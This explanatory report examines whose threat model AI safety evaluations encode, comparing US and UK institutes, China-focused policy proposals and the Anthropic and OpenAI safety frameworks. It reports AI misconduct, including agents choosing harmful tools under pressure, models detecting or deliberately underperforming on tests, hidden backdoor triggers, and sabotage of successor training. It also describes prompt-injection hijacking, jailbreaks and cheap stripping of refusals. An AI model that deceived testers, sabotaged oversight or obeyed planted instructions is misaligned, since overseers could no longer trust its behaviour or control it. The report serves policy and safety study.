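# Whose Threat Model AI Safety Evaluations Encode

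## What a threat model is and how it shapes a test

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes run them on domestic and foreign models. The results inform decisions about release, access and purchase. Because nobody can test for every harm by every person, whoever designs an evaluation must first decide who the wrongdoer is and what they want. Specialists call this a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what skill, resources and access they have, what they might harm, and who would suffer as a result.

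Threat models come from computer security, and sources differ on what they should include. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) lists the actor, the actor's goals and capabilities, and the assets under protection. Neither list includes the people who bear the harm. This omission hardly matters when a company guards its own servers, because the owner is usually also the victim. It matters a good deal for a widely used AI model, because the tester, the developer and the people at risk may live in three different countries.

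### The parts of a threat model

A threat model shapes a test mainly through its choice of actor. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two threat models for the same technology. In one, AI helps cybersecurity experts build weapons that only states could build before. In the other, developers with no security background use it to make automated attack tools. The experts probably need help only with the hardest step, while the developers probably need it with nearly every step, so a test built around one group can miss the danger from the other.

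A threat model also covers the attacker's skill and money, and here the tester's own skill matters too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a misuse test works only if the testers are better than the attacker at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model. They think testers can likely outdo amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are classified. Their best evidence is a pair of results on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When another team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A tester who had stopped at 5% would have mistaken the danger from an unskilled attacker for the model's full danger.

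Access can mean an ordinary account on a public product, a stolen copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an insider's login at the company that built it. A person with an ordinary account faces safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train these into the model or add them around it as filters and access rules. A person who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Barnett and Thiergart point out that once weights are public or stolen, attackers are in essentially the same position as testers. To address the risk from insiders, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) recommend in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that developers limit how many employees can access the weights without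 anyone else's agreement.

The last part, the tools an attacker already has, is easy to overlook, and a test has to state what they are. Uplift is how much using the AI system increases a person's or group's chance of success, compared with using the tools they had before. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to measure it, a randomised trial that compares people working with AI against a status quo baseline. Suppose that 5 of 100 novices complete some dangerous task with a search engine and 20 of 100 complete it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the novices could already download a free model with which 18 of them would complete the task, the uplift drops to 2 points, only because the baseline is higher. Official American guidance on such baselines is still unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first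 draft, open for public comment until February 2027.

### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues, of the evaluation company Pattern Labs, use one invented case to show how a designer gets from a decision-maker's question to a pass mark. In this case, the decision-maker must decide whether a company may deploy an AI system. The fear is that it could enable software developers without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

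The first step is to define the decision. In the example, experts will interpret the results, only the coming year counts, and only infrastructure in the decision-maker's own jurisdiction matters. These choices already determine whose harm is included in the test. Gekker and colleagues point out that a state with no nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. It also follows that a system able to help wreck a power station across the border could pass.

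The next step is to define the threat model itself, along with risk scenarios, which add particular targets and time-frames. This step makes the adversary explicit. The decision-maker is concerned with every type of critical infrastructure, but only with insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure's operators.

The designer uses the insider's situation to identify a critical capability, an ability that would make a decisive difference to this attacker. It might remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the job, or let the attacker work at a much larger scale. General programming doesn't qualify, because the insider can already program, and neither does scouting the target from outside. In this example, the critical capability is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. The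 list would be different for a criminal gang abroad, which has to study the plant and break in before it can move through the network.

Evaluators then need a task that tests the capability. For an insider, a natural one would be a copy of a plant's network in which the AI system starts from an employee's machine. Gekker and colleagues want realistic tasks and note that some earlier evaluations cut off internet access for safety reasons, although real attackers usually have it. Scoring also depends on the adversary. Counting only complete attacks makes sense if the worry is a model acting alone, but if the worry is a person using a model, partial success counts too, because the person may be able to do the rest.

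The last step is to set the threshold, the level at which the capability counts as dangerous. A designer can derive it from a level of risk that the decision-maker will not accept, or from what attackers can already do. In the example, the threshold is code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. The designer can also test that code against the security products that the state requires its infrastructure to use.

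Gekker and colleagues offer the 10% figure as a working assumption and do not derive it. It is hard to see how anyone could without knowing more about the insider. The same score is much more alarming if the attacker can keep trying after a failure. If failed attempts go unnoticed and each attempt is independent, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If the first failure sets off an alarm, the chance stays at 10%.

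Gekker and colleagues add that experts should find a threshold easy to measure and be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it, and that any argument about the threshold should happen before the test. AI companies write such thresholds into their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The scheme is practitioners' advice, and Gekker and colleagues leave its experimental validation to future work. Any blind spot in the threat model also carries over to every later step. Barnett and Thiergart expect threat modelling to miss some risks entirely, and a test designed around the insider would give little warning of them.

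### Three adversaries and the tests that go with them

The infrastructure example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI system could help someone cause severe harm or cause it itself. A safeguard test instead measures how well safeguards hold once a developer has put them in place, often using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Shah and colleagues use capability evaluations to establish whether protective measures are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to establish whether they are sufficient. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than a hired tester, they would give the red team extra advantages, such as looser filter settings or full knowledge of the safeguards.

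In most tests of these two kinds, the adversary is a human misuser who wants the model's help. Trust evaluations instead assess whether buyers and users can rely on a model from a given supplier. The suspected adversary is the supplier, or a foreign state behind it, and the user is the possible victim. Testers look for problems such as political slant or hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a secret trigger activates it.

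They also test for agent hijacking. An AI agent that sorts a person's email has to read what strangers send, and a stranger can plant instructions in a message to make the agent work for the attacker instead of its user. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user attacks the model. Careless engineering can leave an agent open to hijacking as easily as bad intent can, so a poor score is a reason to be wary of the product but only weak evidence about its developer's motives.

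The adversary can also be the model itself. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they borrow from computer security the practice of treating the system as an untrusted insider. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues explicitly put the model in the attacker's place. They gave AI agents a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, with a warning about the consequences of the harmful one. Valid calls to the safe tool returned errors. The experimenters then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, and counted how often the agent called the harmful tool. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool was given an innocent-sounding name, though its description and the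 warning stayed the same.

The percentages come from 2025 models in a simulation built to tempt them, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do such things in ordinary work. The renaming result is harder to dismiss because it suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on a label. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testing can settle the matter when the adversary is a misaligned model. To assess human misuse, a tester only has to find what other humans could get out of the model. But a misaligned model might use abilities that no tester has drawn out, and it might deliberately do badly on the test.

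### The American and British institutes

Arguments over these choices often involve two government bodies, the AI safety institutes that the American and British governments announced in November 2023. Both changed their names in 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would replace the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while continuing work on safety and vulnerabilities. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) traces the government's new term for AI to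 an executive order President Trump issued in September 2026. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published evaluations carry the older name.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center a remit that covers more than one adversary. The remit includes "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and looking for backdoors and malign foreign influence in the systems of "adversaries". The center therefore runs both dangerous-capability and trust evaluations, and it has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The examples don't include a model that turns against its own developer, though the list is open-ended.

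Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the present name of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. By their account, the new name made an existing threat model explicit.

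Ten days later Kyle's ministry told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (statement reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, 2025). The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, criticised the change. It interpreted the UK institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI, and warned that such uses themselves threaten national security.

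Disputes like this one reflect five views of whose threats a test should cover. The first is that evaluations should protect a nation from its rivals, whether those rivals steal its models or sell it their own. The second is that the gravest risks, such as engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, are common to every country, and that countries should work together on testing. China's evaluations reflect a third view, that tests should cover political content and public order as well as loss of control. Critics such as AI Now hold a fourth, that the danger comes from AI developers and their own governments. The fifth comes from countries that rely on AI built elsewhere, where the people exposed to a system's failures had little say in what its developers tested.

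## The view that evaluations should protect a nation from its rivals

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier AI models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced a September 2025 test of three DeepSeek models, describes CAISI's broader mandate. CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and any security vulnerabilities or "malign foreign influence" that come with using an adversary's systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the DeepSeek test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

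Two of those four tasks concern the market, and the announcement lists DeepSeek's running costs and download figures next to its security failings. Combining these makes sense if popularity makes a rival's product dangerous, because whoever controls the supplier then has power over everyone who depends on it. The combination would seem confused to someone who worries only about bioweapons or runaway AI.

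In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) makes the fullest case for treating the supplier as the adversary. Daniel Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department and is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He starts from a 2017 Chinese law that obliges every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. Companies cannot challenge a demand for data in an independent court. Under rules from 2021, Chinese entities must also tell the authorities about security flaws before making them public. So if an American and a Chinese model had the same flaw, China's intelligence services would probably learn of the flaw in the Chinese model first. On this reasoning, nobody can interpret a test score properly without knowing who made the model.

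### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party took up the argument in a joint report on Chinese models, published on 20 November 2026. In the foreword, they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

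US lawmakers examined three American companies that use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

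The comparison with Huawei fits the problem of tracing Chinese models better than that of removing them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms for newer versions, so Beijing cannot simply turn it off. The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Dependence on future Chinese models seems a more serious worry. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its best models.

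Most of the committees' five findings are about industry. They find that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used and hard to track. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports their figure that these models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. The committees also find that companies choose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. They conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that China releases open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to build dependence. Only the fifth finding is about what the models do. It says that the risks are rising as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations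 may not detect".

### Why a tester might need to name the adversary

The committees base that last claim on outside research, which found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. Remler cites a version of this result from the security company CrowdStrike. When a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. That is a relative increase, so a rate of 20 in 100 would become at most 30 in 100.

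There is no reason for a standard coding benchmark to mention Tibetans or Uyghurs. Somebody had to suspect the supplier, think about what the Chinese state cares about, and write prompts based on that. Probably the best argument for naming an adversary when designing a test is that testers then know where to look.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate sabotage. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks and still contain vulnerabilities that only a very specific input activates. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, mentions American studies in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. None of this shows that DeepSeek planted one. Remler allows that some politically slanted behaviour may emerge from the training data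 without anyone asking for it. The CrowdStrike result is little evidence about intent, though insecure code is the same problem for a buyer whether or not anyone intended it.

The committees' other evidence for the fifth finding concerns cyber-attacks, and an ordinary dangerous-capability evaluation was enough to find this problem. An American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also point to breaches that autumn at several of South Korea's largest banks, where, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

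Anyone could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model in much the same way. The difference between the two countries in this case was the decision to release. The chairmen compare Zhipu's model to Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Remler adds that when Chinese operators misused ChatGPT or Claude, the American companies could see it and ban the accounts. Nobody can do that when a model runs on the attacker's own computer. That is a good reason to test powerful open-weight models from any country, and at present many of the most powerful ones are Chinese.

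### Assessments within 72 hours

Remler's main complaint is that the US government has been slow to publish its assessments of Chinese models. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published three, each weeks or months after the evaluators had finished. In a later article, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, he recalls that while he was at the State Department, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. But the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

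He wants the department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release (a new model family or a significant upgrade) by China's leading developers. Each assessment would cover at least agent hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Classified or confidential parts would go to the US government, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. He estimates the cost at $10–20 million a year.

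CAISI's normal pace is still much slower than this. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a release date of 16 June and a completion date of 8 July, 22 days later. But Remler points out that in July, CAISI and UK AISI produced a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days.

Evaluators have good reason to hurry, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. But three days is a short time to find out what a model can do, and a quick test can badly understate a capability, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows. Hijacking and censorship tests suit the deadline better, because testers can prepare the prompts in advance and run them on each new model. Remler argues that even a preliminary assessment is better than none, which seems right as long as buyers do not treat a clean result after three days as clearance.

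He also wants evaluators to ask a different question. Lutnick's message about DeepSeek was that "American AI dominates". Remler thinks such rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens Americans even if an American system is better at it. So he would measure Chinese models against fixed thresholds of danger, and he sorts the dangers into six kinds:

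| Domain | The party uses AI directly | Chinese AI spreads abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physical force | Stronger armed forces and cyber operations | Hostile states and groups obtain dangerous tools |
| Beliefs and information | Surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Foreign systems carry party-aligned ideas and openings for spies |
| Economy and technology | Industrial dominance | Leverage over countries that depend on Chinese AI |

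CAISI's tests can provide some evidence about the first two rows. They can measure little of the bottom row, because industrial dominance depends on factories, subsidies and prices as well as on models. Evaluations would therefore address only part of *Red Lines*, even for a government that accepted all of it.

### Weaknesses that every model shares

One objection to this view is that a test built around a foreign supplier draws attention away from weaknesses found in every model. Some of Remler's own figures support this objection. He reports that almost 77% of attempted prompt injection attacks, the method behind agent hijacking, succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap is large, but a company using a model on which more than a quarter of attacks succeed has a problem, whoever built the model. Remler also concedes that American open-weight models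 are vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning too, and he leaves the risk of uncontrolled autonomous behaviour largely to other researchers.

The usual reply is that the US government tests American models too. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a multi-agency group under CAISI that looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers in models that leading American companies have agreed to submit before release. Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* describes an apparent consensus between industry and government that all frontier models, including Chinese ones, should be tested before and after release.

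Remler thinks the real imbalance is the opposite. Western evaluators spent years on American models and mostly ignored Chinese ones. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI. He found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks.

Remler also reports a case in which outside scrutiny seems to have worked. On a set of harmful biology questions, refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% across successive Tencent models and from 96% to 7% across ByteDance's. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler takes this as a sign that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores. It could also mean that they respond to outside testing, which would be a reason to test their models whatever one thinks of the party.

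These replies answer about half of the objection. American models are tested for misuse, but the part of CAISI's mandate on vulnerabilities and foreign influence mentions only adversaries' systems. The DeepSeek evaluation used American models as the baseline. An American hospital choosing between two American AI agents has just as much reason to ask which one a stranger could hijack.

### Misalignment as a defence problem

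The view can also apply to American models as well as foreign suppliers, since an American model that works against its own operators threatens the nation too. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, discusses this threat. It responds to a January 2026 strategy in which the Defense Department judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

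CNAS agrees about the urgency but expects trust to become the main limit on military AI. Until recently, the systems were too limited to be worth trusting with much. A system that can help plan an operation is more useful if it can access more data and connect to command systems, but commanders will want to allow this only if they are confident about what it will do.

Testing for misalignment overlaps with testing for foreign sabotage. Anthropic researchers trained backdoors into models, which passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. A tester looking for such behaviour faces much the same task whether an enemy planted it or it arose in training, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools help with both. But misalignment can arise without an enemy, and it can get worse as models improve. For example, a targeting system that has learned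 to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it becomes more capable.

War also makes testing harder because it is full of situations that nobody trained the model for, and the enemy will try to create more of them. Some models also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In some misalignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. CNAS warns that if government buyers reject any model whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train models to hide the reasoning without changing the intentions.

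This partly answers the objection about shared weaknesses, since the danger in *Off Target* can come from any developer. But the people protected are still the nation and its forces, which affects what counts as failure. CNAS wants military models to keep secrets, deceive and help with the use of force when authorised, and it lists inappropriate whistleblowing among the ways a model might go wrong. Someone who feared the government more than its enemies might want a model that sometimes blew the whistle.

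### From test results to restrictions

Remler's August 2026 article sets out what the government should do with its test results. He opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models because it would not reach copies that people have already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He proposes instead that NIST write standards for a trustworthy model, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Any model that passed, American or foreign, would count as safe. Remler thinks no Chinese model would currently come close to passing.

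NIST's standards are voluntary unless another body makes them binding. For example, its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as advice and is now a condition in defence contracts. The Commerce Department could use test results to decide which models to restrict, and for which uses.

Remler gives two precedents that imply very different roles for testing. In 2024 the department banned products from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well its antivirus software worked. A similar ban on an AI developer's models would hardly need test results. In 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology, connected vehicles, from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. If it restricted a category of AI models in the same way, test results could help define the category.

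People who hold this view have not settled whether they want Chinese models tested or excluded because of their origin. If ordinary evaluations can miss a hidden trigger, as the House committees warn, a pass does not show that a Chinese model is safe, and the argument starts to favour exclusion, as with the US ban on Kaspersky software. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want both systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A good score would change little for a contractor covered by that ban.

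A second objection is that the tests define harm by one country's interests. Remler's standard for hijacking is the same for everybody, but his standard for ideology cannot be, because an American model that repeated Washington's positions would not be aligned with a foreign adversary. His best defence is that some of the answers at issue, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre, are false in any country. Territorial disputes are harder, because presenting any side's claims as settled fact, including Beijing's, is a fault.

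Chinese critics see commercial motives. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the House inquiry "politically driven" and attribute it to fear of losing technological dominance. Remler proposes testing jointly with allies, which would make the results harder to dismiss as protectionism. The United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods through an international network. Joint testing would help counter the suspicion that CAISI tilts its tests towards American companies. It would do less to widen the range of interests the tests serve, because the partners he has in mind are all American allies.

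Beijing can make the same argument about American models. Lohn suggests that the party may fear dependence on foreign technology that a rival could cut off in a crisis, and that it knows a model can carry its designers' worldview or a hidden trigger. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. Remler would answer that American companies operate under the rule of law and publish far more about their testing. An outsider can check the claim about publishing by reading the documentation, but the claim about the rule of law is a judgement about governments, and CAISI's tests have no bearing on it.

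## The attackers named in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks classify attackers by their knowledge, money and access to the model. Judgements about governments play almost no open part in which attackers the companies prepare for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to "top-tier states" without naming one, and the dangerous outsider it describes in most detail is a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. OpenAI distinguishes novices from experts and has no list of hostile countries either.

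There is a practical case for defining attackers by skill and money rather than nationality, since skill and money determine which steps of an attack a person needs help with. A novice in the United States and a novice in Japan would probably get stuck at the same point in making a pathogen, so one test covers both. A company can also defend itself only by filtering answers, vetting customers and guarding its model weights, so it makes sense to aim these defences at people they can stop.

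A company might leave an attacker out of its safety framework because the model adds little to what that attacker can already do, or because the attacker is too strong to stop. Anthropic has given both reasons at different times. An attacker who gains nothing from a model is no cause for worry, but one the company can't stop is still dangerous, and someone else has to deal with them.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

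Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. Its core is a table of four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic states what it plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is set for the weakest attacker. An AI system crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Anthropic worries mainly about individual users and small teams here. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" set, under which classifiers block dangerous exchanges and Anthropic pays bounties to people who report jailbreaks. Its advice to the industry on theft covers only opportunistic thieves.

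For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the attacker is a well-funded team with PhDs. The question is whether the model could replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm in question is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends guarding the weights of such a model at roughly SL4 on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and rates protection by the strongest attacker it should stop.

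In the third threshold, the potential attacker is an AI system rather than a person. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely by committing sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The company says it can't guarantee that it will always meet its own standard here, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

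The last threshold is automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, with two years of progress made in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows 9-fold a year, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

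At this point, Anthropic wants developers to show that neither users, even those backed by a top-tier state, nor malicious employees with the highest level of access could do catastrophic harm with the model or its stolen weights. It recommends controls on staff and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO".

That is an unusual thing for a company to publish about its own chief executive, but the controls are in the column for the whole industry. In its own column, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. The chief executive and one other officer give final approval to the company's risk reports. The board and an independent trust must approve a report only when its case depends heavily on risks other developers already pose. An outside reviewer must examine any report on models at this level if the public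 version leaves out important information.

### A safety regime in place of nationality

SL4 security is meant to protect model weights from very capable thieves. Anthropic adds that developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", so developers within such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights.

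The likely reasoning is that a stolen model is most dangerous when the thief can run it without safeguards. A rival that has to make the same safety case as the owner might profit greatly from the theft but would add less to the risk of catastrophe. Two such rivals could spend less on defending against each other and more on defending against everyone else.

In the regime Anthropic describes, third parties would decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether their safety arguments are good enough, and countries would harmonise their standards. A developer, whether Chinese or American, would stay on the list of attackers until it came under such a regime. Remler's approach, by contrast, starts from the law of the supplier's country.

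The difference may be smaller in practice. Remler would probably reply that no regime is credible in a country where the intelligence services can demand anything from a company. Anthropic doesn't say who would judge credibility, and governments would mostly disagree about which regimes are credible. A state could also keep every promise about catastrophic risk and still want stolen weights for espionage. The clause exempts nobody for now, since Anthropic describes the regime as something still to be built.

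### Insiders who can reach the weights

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) listed the groups that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

Anthropic left out state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit unknown software flaws. It justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

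Version 2.2 narrowed what "internal employees" meant in the standard's list of attackers. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. The list still included basic insiders, who have no such access, but it no longer included the employees best placed to steal the weights.

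Anthropic wrote the standard for models that could help novices build weapons, and it explains the revision in the current policy's changelog. It feared that a large number of people would use an unguarded model, and it considered a universal jailbreak (one that works across many different requests) a likelier route to that than theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic reasoned that they made little difference to the risk. The standard also applied to models that could automate junior research work, but the worry there was sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft.

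This argument works for an insider who keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but it is less convincing for one who posts them online. One such leak would give the unguarded model to everybody, so the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the number of eventual users. A company also can't recall leaked weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. Anthropic could still be right if a leak is unlikely enough, but it gave no estimate of how likely either event was.

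The standard left out insiders, but Anthropic (2026) still publishes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to restrict their access to weights. The plan would end standing access and require more than one person to approve temporary access. Outsiders could not hold the company to this plan as they could to the standard.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework again covers insiders with the highest access, but only at the automated-research threshold and mainly as a recommendation. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced the division into two columns. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now sees this as a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace,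 and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The company's own column lists what it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and the industry column lists what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low. The company says it "cannot commit to following [the industry recommendations] unilaterally".

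Nearly all the strongest attackers are in the table's industry column, as is SL4 security. In its own column, Anthropic promises only to look for a defence against "the world's best-resourced attackers", through ambitious research projects on how to protect weights from them. The table therefore includes attackers the company may not currently be able to stop.

Anthropic makes some firmer promises that depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a model at the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it promises no delay if a careless competitor is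 close behind, which is the scenario that led it to rewrite the policy.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new risk reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to report. An unkept promise does seem to protect nobody, but the old promise gave outsiders something definite to hold Anthropic to, and a recommendation to the whole industry gives them much less.

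### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two levels of danger. At the High level in biology and chemistry, a model meaningfully helps "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, create known threats. At the Critical level, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory tools. OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model.

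The choice of attacker also determines how OpenAI runs its tests. Testers try to draw out as much of the model's capability as the imagined attacker could. They use a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available, and OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, testers would also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

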